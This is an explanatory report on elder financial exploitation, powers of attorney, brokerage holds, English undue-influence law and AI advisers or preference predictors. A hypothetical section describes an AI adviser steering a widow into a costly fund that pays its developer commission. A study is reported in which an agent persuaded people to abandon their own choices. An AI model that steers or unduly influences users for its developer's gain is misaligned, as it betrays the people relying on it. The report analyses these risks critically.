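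Relatives were responsible for about 58% of the exploitation that Peterson and colleagues counted, friends and neighbours for 17% and paid home carers for 15%. Most relatives who help with money do not steal it, but the people best placed to hold a power of attorney are therefore also the most likely to steal, mainly because they have access to the money.

Official complaint figures mostly cover fraud by strangers rather than by people the victim knows. The FBI received 201,266 complaints from people over 60 in 2025, with reported losses of more than $7.7 billion, or about $38,000 per complaint. The Federal Trade Commission's figure for the same year was just over $3 billion (Cohen, 2026, *Edward Jones backs senior protection rules after $3 million account freeze*). Both totals include only victims who realised what had happened and reported it. In 2023 AARP, an organisation for older Americans,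 combined survey rates with average losses and estimated that total losses, including unreported ones, were $28.3 billion a year. People the victim knew took more than two-thirds of that amount. The estimate is subject to all the uncertainties in the surveys, but it is a better guide than complaints to exploitation within families.

### Noticing one's own decline

A durable power of attorney would be less risky if people could tell when their judgement was starting to fail, because they could tighten the arrangements in time. In *Aging and Financial Decision Making* (2015), Gamble, Boyle and colleagues repeatedly tested older people in the Chicago area to see whether they can. As people's cognition declined, so did their financial knowledge and general confidence, but not their confidence in managing their own money. They also became more likely to get help with financial decisions, so some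 of them, or their families, had noticed something. Still, a person's confidence that she manages money well appears to be weak evidence that she does.

Missed bill payments may be an early sign of dementia. *Financial Presentation of Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias* (Nicholas, Langa and colleagues, 2020) linked the credit records and Medicare claims of more than 81,000 Americans who lived alone. Six years before diagnosis, people later diagnosed with dementia were already missing more payments than those who were not. Two and a half years before diagnosis, they were also more likely to have credit scores in the lowest band.

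Still, the early difference was small, at 7.7% against 7.3% for similar people who did not develop dementia. A bank that treated a late payment as a sign of dementia would nearly always be wrong. The study is more useful for showing that trouble with money starts, on average, years before a diagnosis. During those years the person may be confident and legally able to sign whatever a helpful lawyer gives her. The widow should therefore choose her safeguards before she thinks she needs them.

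### Safeguards the widow can write in

Her simplest option is to appoint two agents and require both to sign for anything large. She has to say so in the document, because under the model law each agent can otherwise act alone. Requiring two signatures slows things down, and stalls them if one agent falls ill. It also protects her only if she picks the two people separately. Lieberman and Van Holt would have countersigned each other's cheques, and in the District of Columbia a father and daughter who were joint guardians stole together.

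The widow can also require her agent to send yearly accounts to someone else, perhaps a niece or an accountant. This fills the main gap in the model law, since somebody would see the figures without having to suspect anything first. But the agent writes the accounts, so they have the same weakness as a guardian's. View-only access avoids this by letting the niece see the bank transactions as they happen, without being able to move any money. The widow gives up some privacy, and the niece has to keep looking. Financial firms are starting to do some of this monitoring themselves. Cohen reports that in June 2026 the brokerage Edward Jones announced a partnership with a software company, Carefull, that lets its 20,000 advisers monitor clients' assets held elsewhere.

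Limits on gifts rule out a common excuse for taking a parent's money, which is that the parent wanted the agent to have it. Under the model law, an agent can make gifts only if the document expressly allows them, and a general permission covers only modest sums, up to the annual federal gift tax exemption for each recipient. An agent who is not a close relative normally can't use the power to give herself a share of the property. But the document can override all of these limits, so they offer little protection if the thief drafts it.

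A brokerage may call a customer's trusted contact if it is worried about her or cannot reach her, but the contact has no authority over the account. American brokerages must make reasonable efforts to obtain a name when a customer opens an account. *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026), from FINRA, the industry body that regulates American brokerages, reports that only 42% of investors said in 2024 that they had given one, up from 38% in 2021. Among those who hadn't, 81% did not remember anyone asking, and about half said they would be willing. FINRA wants to let firms say "emergency contact" instead of "trusted contact", because customers may find it more familiar. State securities regulators support the change but also want clearer rules on verifying the contact (NASAA, 2026). Lieberman's clients show why verification matters, since many of them would presumably have named Steen if asked whom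 to call in an emergency.

It is hard to know how much theft these safeguards prevent, because agencies hear of so few cases that a fall in reports could mean either less theft or better concealment. The case for the safeguards rests mainly on how known thefts worked. On that basis, view-only access seems the most valuable, because it does not depend on the agent's honesty or the widow's memory. But all the safeguards assume that she has a second person to name. Whitlatch and Diller recommend developing supporters for older people who have no network of their own, the group from which Van Holt picked her clients.

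### Holding the money

A brokerage can also step in without being asked. FINRA's Rule 2165 lets a firm hold a withdrawal or a sale of securities if it reasonably believes that someone has financially exploited the customer, is doing so or is about to. The customer must be 65 or older, or a younger adult who the firm reasonably believes cannot protect their own interests because of an impairment. The firm must tell the people authorised on the account and the trusted contact about the hold within two business days, but may leave out anyone it suspects of the exploitation.

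The first hold lasts up to 15 business days, and the firm can extend it to 25. The firm can extend it again, to a maximum of 55 business days (eleven weeks), only if it has reported the matter to a state agency, a state regulator or a court and still believes that exploitation is taking place. A state agency can ask for longer. The rule permits but does not require holds. If a firm restricts the whole account, it must still allow legitimate payments, such as regular bills.

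FINRA thinks 55 days is too short for a hold. In a 2020 survey, 53% of the firms that responded had been unable to resolve a disputed withdrawal within 25 business days. Of the firms with cases that took longer, 59% said these took between 51 and 100 business days on average. On 13 August 2026, FINRA (2026) asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to approve holds of up to 145 business days, or nearly seven months. It also proposed a separate delay of up to 10 business days for customers of any age when a firm suspects fraud. The House of Representatives passed a bill on exploitation in June, but the Senate had not approved it when Cohen wrote in August.

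Larry Williams, an 86-year-old retired IBM salesman in Dallas, has experienced the rule as a client. He had been with Edward Jones for two decades and had about $3 million there. In Cohen's account, which draws on The Dallas Morning News, he asked to withdraw money to help relatives in difficulty, pay $10,000 in tax, cover his monthly bills and keep something for emergencies. The firm asked him for seven documents and locked him out of the account after he produced only six. Williams said that staff had alluded to his age and to dementia, and had implied that "they need to take control of me". He has since begun moving his money to Merrill Lynch.

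Edward Jones would not discuss the details but said it follows industry-required safeguards. Its director of senior client protection, Mike Duff, said age is a factor but never the only one. Other warning signs include a sudden change in a client's withdrawals, or a new companion who takes over the conversation. Large gifts to relatives in distress fit a common pattern of exploitation, but an old man with $3 million might also make them simply because his family needs help.

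Several people who responded to FINRA's proposals in March 2026 made the general objection. Yon, an individual investor, feared "unjustified interference" in the name of protection (*Comments on Regulatory Notice 26-02 (Proposed Rule Revisions)*, 2026). The American Securities Association, an industry group, warned against "months-long freezes" for investors who have done nothing wrong (quoted in InvestmentNews, *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal*). The burden of proof is also the reverse of the one in England's Mental Capacity Act, under which whoever says that an adult lacks capacity has to show it. Williams had to show that his withdrawal was in order, although nobody had assessed him and the rule does not require an assessment.

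Even a careful firm will delay many honest customers' withdrawals. Suppose 20 of 1,000 unusual withdrawals involve exploitation. If staff recognise 16 of the 20 and wrongly suspect only 5% of the rest, they will place 65 holds, 49 of them on people who simply want their own money. These numbers are invented, but the result is typical of any search for something uncommon.

Holds can still be defended because a needless hold does less harm than a missed fraud. The 49 customers have to wait, but the other 16 may keep savings that they could never earn again. Unlike guardianship, a hold also leaves the customer's legal capacity intact, and Williams was able to take his business elsewhere. Some fraud works by hurrying competent people, and a few days away from the caller may be enough to protect them.

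This is a good argument for short holds, but it weakens as they get longer. A ten-day delay does most people little harm, and if it applies at every age, it doesn't single out a 66-year-old as suspect. A seven-month hold may make a customer miss a house purchase or a tax deadline. Under the August proposal, a firm could extend a hold past 55 days if it had asked the authorities for an update and heard nothing, so an honest customer could wait longer because an agency was slow. FINRA acknowledges that some investors will feel that holds intrude on their autonomy more than they protect them, and that it can't gauge how large such burdens are. Its evidence of benefit is not much firmer. In a 2020 review, FINRA called its protections for older investors helpful and effective, but it relied on feedback from interested parties, which can't show how many holds prevented theft and how many blocked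 legitimate payments such as taxes.

Giving an AI agent access to a bank account is much like signing a durable power of attorney. If a widow lets an agent pay bills and move savings, the permission stays in force after she stops reading the statements, and if her judgement declines, she may still feel as confident in the arrangement as ever. She can use most of the safeguards that apply to powers of attorney. The permission could cover only named payees, cap each payment and expire every six months unless she renews it, preferably after talking it through with her daughter. The bank could hold large transfers for a few days and notify the daughter, using contact details that the agent can't change. It should also give the daughter view-only access. If the widow uses a second AI system to check the transactions, the agent should not choose it, and it should preferably come from a different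 developer, since two copies of the same model may have the same faults.

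## Undue influence and independent advice in English lending cases

A helper often doesn't need a power of attorney, because the principal will sign whatever a trusted person puts in front of her. If she has mental capacity, the Mental Capacity Act leaves the decision with her. Her protection then comes from the older doctrine of undue influence, which lets a court cancel a transaction because of how someone obtained her agreement.

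The leading case is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), decided by the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. The judges heard eight appeals together. In each, a wife had given a bank a charge over her share of the family home as security for the debts of her husband or his company, so the bank could take the home if the debts weren't paid. In seven, the bank was trying to enforce the charge, and the wife said she had signed under her husband's undue influence. In the eighth, the wife was suing the solicitor who had advised her.

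### Proved and presumed influence

Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading speech, began by noting that people constantly try to influence one another, mostly by acceptable means. Influence is undue when the resulting consent "ought not fairly to be treated as the expression of a person's free will". He thought it impossible to be more precise because people gain influence over one another in too many ways.

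A claimant can prove undue influence directly, by showing threats or other open pressure. But someone who trusts another person to look after her affairs may agree to his proposals without any pressure, so she may have no direct evidence. The court can still infer undue influence if she proves both that the transaction calls for explanation and that she placed trust and confidence in him or he gained some other ascendancy over her. Unless he then produces evidence that he did not abuse his position, the court will normally find that he did.

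In *Bainbrigge v Browne* (1881), a father short of money persuaded his children to use their future inheritance as security for his mortgage debts. The judge found no direct evidence that he had pressured them. But they were still partly under his control and knew little about business, and this was enough to require him to explain the transaction. He never came to court to do so, so the children won.

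In some relationships, the claimant doesn't have to prove the trust either. Courts presume it between parent and child, guardian and ward, trustee and beneficiary, solicitor and client, and doctor and patient, and the other side cannot dispute it. In *Undue Influence*, a commentary on the case, Ho (2002) reads this as settling only that the stronger party had influence. The stronger party can still try to show that he did not misuse it. The presumption does not cover husband and wife, because wives often give their husbands large benefits out of affection. It does not normally cover banker and customer either.

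Without the second condition, Nicholls pointed out, courts would have to infer undue influence from every birthday present from a child to a parent and every client's agreement to pay a solicitor's reasonable fees. The test he adopted comes from *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), in which a woman had given away almost all her property. A gift calls for explanation if it is too large to be accounted for by friendship, family ties, charity or other ordinary motives. The explanation has to be stronger when the transaction is worse for the weaker party. Ho objects that "calls for explanation" only restates a conclusion the judge has already reached by looking at the disadvantage. That is fair, but judges at least have to compare the disadvantage with what people in that relationship usually do for each other.

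By this standard, a wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts does not usually call for explanation. She gets nothing for it directly, but the family may live on what the business earns. Nicholls also allowed husbands some exaggeration about the business's prospects. But he said that a husband whose wife relies on him to make the major financial decisions owes her candour and fairness, and abuses his influence if he puts his own interests first and then chooses for both of them.

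### What the lender and the solicitor must do

A wife who proves undue influence by her husband has a good case against him, but the bank trying to take the house has usually done nothing to her. To stop the bank, she must also show that it should have been alert to the risk of undue influence and that it failed to take reasonable steps to reduce that risk.

Lawyers describe a bank in this position as "put on inquiry". Nicholls admitted that the phrase is misleading, because the bank does not have to inquire into anything. He set a low, easily recognised threshold. A bank is put on inquiry whenever one person stands surety for another, which means taking on liability for the other's debt, and their relationship is not commercial. The bank does not have to work out how much a particular daughter trusts her father. An earlier case had extended the principle to a junior employee who gave an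 unlimited guarantee of her employer's overdraft, secured by a charge over her flat.

The bank must then write to the wife directly. It must tell her that a solicitor will have to confirm in writing that he has explained the documents and their practical consequences to her, and that the purpose is to prevent her from disputing the deal later. It asks her to choose the solicitor and must wait for her own reply before going ahead. It must also send the solicitor the financial facts, normally including the reason for the loan, its amount and terms, and how much the husband already owes. If the husband does not consent to this disclosure, the transaction cannot proceed. If the bank suspects that the husband has misled her or that she is not acting freely, it must tell the solicitor why. Finally, it must obtain the solicitor's written confirmation.

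The solicitor has to meet the wife face to face, without her husband, and use plain language. He explains that she could lose her home and be made bankrupt, and that the bank might later increase the loan without asking her. They discuss what she owns and whether the couple has other assets that could repay the debt. He must tell her clearly that the choice is hers, then ask whether she wants to go ahead or have him negotiate, perhaps for a limit on her liability. If the bank withholds information he needs, he should refuse to give the confirmation.

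The solicitor does not have to satisfy himself that the wife is free from her husband's influence. The Court of Appeal had wanted solicitors to do this, and to stop acting for any client who failed the test but insisted on signing. Nicholls thought this requirement went much too far. Many wives would be outraged by the questions, solicitors would rarely have the evidence to reach an answer, and the husband would have to pay for the attempt. The solicitor does not have to approve of the deal either. He should advise against it if he thinks it is bad for her, but she may sign anyway for reasons of her own. He must decline to act further only if she is obviously being "grievously wronged".

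This is close to the Mental Capacity Act's tolerance of unwise decisions, and it puts most of the risk of bad advice on the wife. If the solicitor advises her badly, she can sue him, but the bank can still take the house unless it knew, or should have realised, that she had not been properly advised.

### Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank

When Catherine Waller-Edwards met Nicholas Bishop, a property developer, in 2011, she was emotionally vulnerable. She owned a home worth about £600,000 with no mortgage, and had £150,000 in savings and a pension of £7,000 a year, according to Stanyer in the Law Society Gazette. Bishop persuaded her to exchange the home and the savings for a house he was building, which he expected to be worth about £750,000. On those figures the exchange was even, but the new house already had a debt secured on it.

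In 2013 they remortgaged the new house for £384,000. According to *Banks Beware!* (Madge-Wyld and Allan, 2025), the bank was told that about £233,000 would clear the existing mortgages, £100,000 would go towards another home for the couple, and £39,500 would pay off Bishop's own car loan and credit card. In fact, he used £142,000 to pay his former wife as part of their divorce. The relationship ended soon after the remortgage. Waller-Edwards stayed in the house, the payments fell into arrears, and in 2021 the bank began proceedings to repossess it.

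The trial judge found that she had agreed to the remortgage under Bishop's undue influence. But he and two higher courts held that the bank had not been put on inquiry, because this was a joint loan. When two people borrow together, both appear to benefit, and a bank need not take the *Etridge* steps unless it knows the money is really for one of them. The Court of Appeal said that judges should look at a mixed loan as a whole and decide, "as a matter of fact and degree", whose purposes it served. About a tenth of this loan was for Bishop's debts.

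In *Waller-Edwards (Appellant) v One Savings Bank Plc (Respondent)* (2025), the UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach. Lady Simler held that a bank is put on inquiry if it can see that more than a trivial part of a non-commercial joint loan will pay off only one borrower's debts. For that part, the other borrower is a surety who takes on a liability and gets nothing in return. The risk that someone has pressured her is just as high if the couple also borrow for a shared purpose. The rule is also easy to apply because the bank only has to read the application, and the steps it must then take are simple and cheap. The £39,500 was not trivial and the bank had not taken those steps, so Waller-Edwards could have the mortgage set aside.

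The rule is clear, but the protection it gives depends on what the stronger party tells the bank. The bank knew about the car loan and the credit card because it had required Bishop to pay them off. It did not know about the divorce payment, which was more than three times as large. If Bishop had owed only the divorce payment, he could have told the bank the same story about a second home, and Waller-Edwards would probably have lost the house, even though his influence over her would have been the same.

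Eleanor Rowan, a law lecturer at Cardiff University, had identified this weakness before the Supreme Court ruled. In *Economic abuse, the bank, and the devil in the detail* (2025), she argues that the law rewards lenders for knowing as little as possible. She gives the example of Sue Wong, a woman with cerebral palsy whose partner persuaded her to put up her property as security for more than £100,000, mainly for his new business. He presented her as a director of the company, and banks need not take the *Etridge* steps for commercial guarantees. Wong won because the lender's agent had met her and noticed how passive and confused she was, so the lender would have been safer if nobody had met her. Rowan would require banks to speak to each borrower about the loan, even if it appears to benefit both.

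Nicholls had rejected that kind of inquiry, because banks cannot investigate what happens between a couple in private. But asking Waller-Edwards what she thought the money was for would have been much less intrusive. Bishop had deceived her too, so her answer would have matched his story, but a bank employee could have told her how to make sure the money went where he said.

### Six definitions and a persuasive daughter

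Bishop gained from his influence and lied about the money, so nearly any definition of undue influence would cover him. The definitions differ more over honest helpers. Suppose the widow's daughter wants nothing for herself and never lies or threatens, but is so persuasive that her mother comes to agree with her about everything. Craigie (2021), in *Conceptualising ‘Undue Influence’ in Decision-Making Support for People with Mental Disabilities*, distinguishes six definitions of undue influence. Two of the English cases she discusses are useful tests because both involved a parent who apparently meant well.

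In *Re T*, a pregnant woman, T, refused blood transfusions in hospital. She raised the subject unprompted, straight after spending time alone with her mother, a Jehovah's Witness. T herself had given up that faith. Her baby was stillborn, and she then became unconscious and could not be asked again. In *Brent v NB*, a young man with cerebral palsy and a brain injury, known as MB, had been offered a stay in a residential rehabilitation unit. His mother, who said of their relationship "we are one opinion", strongly opposed the stay, and so did he.

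The simplest definition of undue influence is a list of forbidden methods, like the UN disability committee's. Such a list gives helpers clear guidance, but it would not cover the daughter, who uses no threats, deception or manipulation, and there is little sign that either mother used them. Under this definition, someone can take over another person's decisions completely as long as she does it kindly and honestly.

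English courts more often ask whether the person's will was overborne. In *Hall v Hall*, an old case about a will, the judge said that a person "may be led but not driven". Persuasion, however strong, is acceptable if it convinces her, but not if it overpowers her without convincing her. Her condition matters as well as the helper's conduct, because merely talking at a very sick person may wear her down until she agrees for the sake of peace. In *Re T*, Lord Donaldson asked whether the patient means what she says or is only saying it for a quiet life or to please someone. He told doctors to consider how tired, ill or depressed the patient is, how close she is to the person persuading her, and whether the argument has special force, as a religious one may. The Court of Appeal found ample evidence that T's mother had influenced her unduly, although the mother was presumably sincere.

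On this test, the daughter has done nothing wrong if her mother is truly convinced. The court in *Brent v NB* similarly accepted that MB's objection was his own wish, despite his mother's pervasive influence. But conviction is hard to tell from surrender, because the widow would say yes to the flat in either case, and after a year of agreeing with her daughter she might not know the difference herself.

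The third definition is the inference used in *Etridge*. People who rely on a helper nearly always trust that helper, so the result would depend on whether the decision calls for explanation. A prudent move to a flat near the daughter does not, so nobody would question it. If the widow talked to her daughter and then decided to spend her savings on a cottage by the sea, the daughter might have to explain, even if her mother had dreamed of the cottage for years. The inference works well against helpers who profit or cause harm, but it misses those who push people into sensible decisions they do not want.

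Another approach treats undue influence as a form of mental incapacity. In *Re A*, a court held that a woman with a learning disability lacked capacity to decide about contraception because her husband's pressure left her unable to weigh the arguments. An expert in *Brent v NB* similarly suggested that MB could not weigh the decision because he could not conceive of a life separate from his mother's. The judge avoided the question by finding that MB lacked capacity because of his brain injury. This approach would protect the widow poorly. It would apply only if she had an impairment, and she would then lose the right to decide because her daughter was too persuasive.

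The High Court's power to protect people who have capacity, which it used in the case of the elderly couple and their son, depends on the person being vulnerable as well as influenced. In a later case it intervened between an elderly man, Mr Meyers, and the son he wanted to live with. The judge found no evidence that the son had forced him, and called the influence "malign in its effect if not its intention". The court could also intervene against a well-meaning daughter, but only if the judge regarded her mother as vulnerable. Craigie doubts that vulnerability adds anything, since the overborne-will test already takes the person's condition into account. She also fears that judges will treat disabled people as vulnerable by default.

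Craigie's own proposal, which draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, is that a helper's influence is undue if it limits the person's ability to respond to the options as they are, or limits what the two of them can say to each other about those options. A helper may explain consequences, ask what matters to the person and train her to decide, but may not add considerations of the helper's own, such as a reward, a threat or emotional pressure. Even an uninvited "If I were you" might shut the discussion down. The daughter passes this test as long as her mother still raises objections and gets real answers. MB's case would probably fail it, because two people who share the same opinion have nothing to discuss.

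Craigie thinks the overborne will, the inference and her own proposal could each suit supported decision-making, but admits that hers might make decisions too easy to overturn. That is a serious problem for a court, which would have to reconstruct private conversations, and for a bank that needs to know whether a sale is final. But her definition is the most useful of the six as advice to helpers, because it describes those who are honest but overpowering and gives them something to change before the decision is made.

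### How well independent advice works

Independent advice is the main protection in the lending cases, and it is better at correcting mistakes than at countering pressure. Lord Bingham, another of the judges in *Etridge*, thought the required steps would almost eliminate the risk that a husband had misled his wife about the facts, but only reduce the risk that he had coerced her. Nicholls accepted that someone may understand a transaction fully and still be under another person's influence. Whether advice had "an emancipating effect" depends on the evidence in each case.

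Research with the wives supports this. *Commerce over care* (Rowan, 2025) cites a 1997 study by Belinda Fehlberg in which wives had signed because they felt they had to do as their husbands told them. A wife in that position already knows that she could lose the house, and an hour with a solicitor does not change what will happen at home if she refuses, or make her less afraid of it.

Advice can also become a formality. The wives' lawyers in *Etridge* called the existing system a charade in which banks collected certificates from solicitors who had explained very little. Nicholls found the quality of the advice the most disturbing feature of some of the appeals, and set out the solicitor's duties in detail to improve it. Rowan later interviewed 22 solicitors who give this advice. Most described giving information about the transaction and getting it completed, with little effort to learn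 about the client's situation. They saw themselves as "facilitators and not frustrators of commercial transactions", according to her research as quoted in Legal Futures' *Solicitors “letting down” women subjected to economic abuse*. Rowan's earlier doctoral thesis, *Commerce over care* (2021), drew on interviews with 28 solicitors, some of whom had defended former sureties against repossession. It concluded that *Etridge* had done more for lenders than for sureties.

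The samples are small and can't show how many women changed their minds after a meeting. But people describing their own work have little reason to make it sound careless, so the finding is fairly believable. It also fits the incentives. The bank needs a certificate more than good advice, because the certificate protects it whether or not the advice is good. The solicitor may rarely do this work and may want to keep the clients who send it.

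The rules allow the wife's solicitor to also act for her husband. Nicholls decided that the extra cost of a separate solicitor outweighed the benefit, and that some wives would prefer a family solicitor they knew. Ho considers the risk of conflict extreme, because the same person owes the wife a full explanation and has a business reason not to disturb the deal. In the *Waller-Edwards* remortgage, one solicitor acted for both borrowers, and Bishop asked him to send part of the money to Bishop's former wife without Waller-Edwards's knowledge. Ho would also require two meetings, one for the explanation and a later one for the signature, which would at least give a hurried client time to think.

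An honest and careful adviser may still not know enough to help. In *Greene King v Stanley*, parents who planned to use their home to supplement their pension charged it to help their son buy a pub. A solicitor correctly told them that they could lose the home if their son defaulted. But neither the solicitor nor the parents could tell how large that risk was, because the lender had not told the solicitor how poor the son's finances were, or that there was already a lawsuit over the purchase of the pub. The Court of Appeal held that the lender had not taken reasonable steps.

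*Etridge* deals with this by requiring the bank to send the solicitor the financial facts. Even then, the solicitor only has to explain what happens to the wife if the business fails, and may have no idea how likely that is. This explanation is adequate for a guarantee, since the main danger is losing the house, which anyone can understand. It is much less useful when the danger is that a complicated recommendation is wrong, because an adviser who cannot judge the recommendation can only tell the client that it might be.

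### A fund recommended by an AI adviser

This example illustrates how these rules might extend to AI, and does not state current law. The widow has sold her house and has £400,000 to invest. Her AI adviser recommends a fund that charges 1.2% a year, which is £4,000 a year more than she would pay for a similar fund that charges 0.2%. The recommended fund's managers pay the adviser's developer 0.5% a year, or £2,000, for as long as she stays invested. She accepts the recommendation, as she has accepted all the adviser's others for the past two years.

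To use the presumption, she would first have to persuade a court to treat the adviser's influence as the developer's. She could use her two years of following its advice to prove that she trusted it. The choice of fund calls for explanation, since few people would knowingly pay six times as much for a similar product. Her monthly subscription to the adviser would not call for explanation, just as a solicitor's reasonable fees do not. The developer would then have to show that the commission did not affect the recommendation, perhaps with records of the funds the adviser compared and tests of what it recommends to similar customers when no commission is payable.

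Shifting the burden of proof would help her because the developer holds nearly all the evidence. She could not find the flaw in the recommendation herself, but she would only need to show that she relied on the adviser and that the result was odd. Someone would still have to notice the charges and bring a case, probably years later. Whether the developer should be allowed to take the commission is a separate question about its duties to her.

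The lender's steps could work earlier. Any large transfer that an AI adviser recommended and its developer profits from would put the bank holding the widow's £400,000 on inquiry. As in *Waller-Edwards*, the bank would need to see this from the instruction itself, so the developer would have to declare its commission there. The bank would then contact the widow through a channel the adviser cannot read or answer, explain why it was asking, and invite her to choose a reviewer. It would send the reviewer the charges, the commission and the prices of comparable funds. The widow and the reviewer would talk without the adviser, and she would give her answer a few days later.

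The reviewer would have to be able to judge the fund. A solicitor who explained that investments can fall as well as rise would satisfy something like the *Etridge* minimum but miss the problem. A financial planner paid a fixed fee could spot it in minutes, and a second AI system from an unconnected developer might too. The check should be limited to large or unusual transactions. If the widow had to complete it for every payment, she would soon click through it without reading, and the bank would have another certificate to rely on if she challenged a transaction.

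Neither protection applies if the AI adviser recommends the cheap fund and the adviser's developer earns nothing from the sale. The widow may depend on the adviser just as heavily, but the transaction needs no explanation and the bank has no reason to call her. She is in the same position as the mother of the persuasive daughter, and the best sign of trouble is that she no longer disagrees with the adviser about anything.

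## AI as supporter or stand-in for people with impaired capacity

AI systems are starting to do both jobs that the law gives to a disabled person's helper. Some explain choices to people with dementia, or to their carers. Others would stand in for people who can no longer choose, by predicting what they would want. Relatives usually do this second job today, so an AI system has to predict more accurately than they do.

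### How well relatives predict

In 2006, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 studies of how well surrogates, the people who decide for a patient, know the patient's wishes. Unconscious patients can't be asked what they want, so the studies used people who could still answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes how patients said whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator in an imagined illness, and their surrogates separately guessed their answers. The review covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates.

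*Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reports that surrogates were right about patients' treatment wishes about 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them than when the law had assigned them, and having discussed treatment beforehand did not significantly help. Later figures are similar. In the studies of scenarios involving cognitive impairment collected in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, agreement ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. Some of the error comes from the surrogates' own attitudes. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside.

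These percentages can make surrogates look better informed than they are. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports a study that asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about treatment for a stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and nothing, surrogates predicted the patient's answer 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so guessing "yes" for everyone would have been slightly more accurate. Across all four scenarios, raw agreement was 76.5%, but a statistic that corrects for chance agreement was close to zero. Tests of a predictor should therefore compare it with always guessing the most common answer, as well as with the family's predictions.

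### A predictor trained on one person

Rid and Wendler formally proposed a "patient preference predictor" in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, values and treatment preferences, then use patterns in the answers to estimate what a particular patient would want. Critics objected that this treats a patient as typical of people of the same age, sex and education, when the patient's own reasons are what matter.

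In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded by proposing a preference predictor trained on the individual patient, which they call the P4. It could learn from the patient's emails, blog posts, social media, health records and transcribed conversations with doctors. While she still had capacity, she could also answer questions about imagined illnesses or play a game that made her choose between things she valued. If little of this material existed, her relatives could answer questions about her instead.

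Developers would fine-tune a general language model on her material, training it further so that it keeps its command of language but answers more as she would. They could give her medical questionnaires more weight than her shopping history by training the model on them more times. A doctor would then describe her condition and the available treatments. The P4 would predict which treatment she would choose, how strongly she would prefer it, and how she would want the decision made, including how much say her family should have.

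Developers also have to decide what counts as a correct answer. In a BMJ blog post, a team planning a predictor for resuscitation decisions listed several options, including the instruction on the patient's file, what the patient would have wanted, and what the patient and doctor would have agreed after talking. A model trained on hospital files could become very good at predicting what hospitals do, which may differ from what patients would have wanted.

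In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) propose testing the P4 the way researchers test relatives' predictions, by giving healthy people scenarios and comparing their answers with what was predicted. They would also study people close to losing capacity, using only older data to predict the answers those people give shortly before losing it and, if they recover, afterwards. However, someone who recovers may answer differently than she would have before she fell ill.

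### Results so far

By April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not completed a full P4. The closest thing came from a team that included Starke and Jox, who had criticized the idea as overly optimistic. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 Swiss people to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used data likely to be in health records, and a third added richer information about personal preferences. The team repeatedly trained the models on four-fifths of the people and tested them on the rest. The best result was 70.6%, and all three models predicted people's wishes better than their partners did.

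That is better evidence than a comparison with the 68% from 2006, because the models and the partners were predicting the same people's answers to the same question. The result is still modest and concerns one yes-or-no decision. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports similar accuracy, about 70%, for GPT-4, now an old model, on choices between two cancer treatments that differed in survival, side effects and cost. The 50 "patients" were synthetic, generated from real patients' answers. Accuracy improved little after the model had seen about ten sample answers, so more data about a person may not help as much as the P4's supporters hope.

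A Singapore study, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2026), reported a higher number. The researchers built an agent on GPT-4o for advance care planning, in which people record the treatment they would want if they lost capacity. Fifteen people aged 41 to 68 told the agent what they valued in life, then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. In each, before seeing the agent's recommendation and reasons, they said whether they would want resuscitation. They agreed with the recommendation in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%). The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* page cites this figure in support of a system being developed there.

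But the figure counts people who agreed after reading the agent's argument. The agent's recommendation matched what they had chosen before reading it in only 56 cases, or about 75%. A rule that ignored the person and chose resuscitation in the two scenarios with the better outlook, but not in the other three, would have matched 53. That rule relies on hindsight and the sample is tiny, but the study gives little reason to think the agent had learned much about any individual.

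In the other 19 cases, the agent recommended the opposite of what the person had just chosen. In nine of them, the person came to agree with the agent.

### Three objections

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that others ought to act on the answer. A predictor can help only with the factual question, so even an accurate prediction is not a decision. One woman in the Singapore workshops chose resuscitation in most scenarios, although she thought it seldom worked, because she wanted her children to know that someone had tried. A model could learn to predict her choice without capturing that it depended on her children, who might tell the doctors that they would rather let her go in peace.

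Earp and colleagues reply that the P4 would inform relatives and doctors, and could predict whether a patient would want her family to have the last word. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for a patient liked the idea of a predictor but wanted surrogates to decide how to use it. Some feared that hospitals would use it to refuse expensive care. Formal authority may not be enough to keep the family in charge, though. *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* raises the worry that an accurate predictor could come to bind surrogates and clinicians. If the predictor has a good record, a daughter will have to explain her decision only when she overrules the prediction.

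The second objection is that the patient may have changed. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review by Auriemma and colleagues in which most patients' end-of-life preferences were stable but about 30% changed unpredictably, and replies that this limits any prediction, human or AI. That is true about accuracy, but the widow's case is harder. A model trained on her old emails would probably predict that she would refuse to sell the house, although she now asks every day to leave it. Predicting her earlier answer more accurately would not show that it should outweigh her present one, and may make the present one easier to ignore. Earp and colleagues accept that carers should ask about a patient's present wishes, which may deserve weight in their own right.

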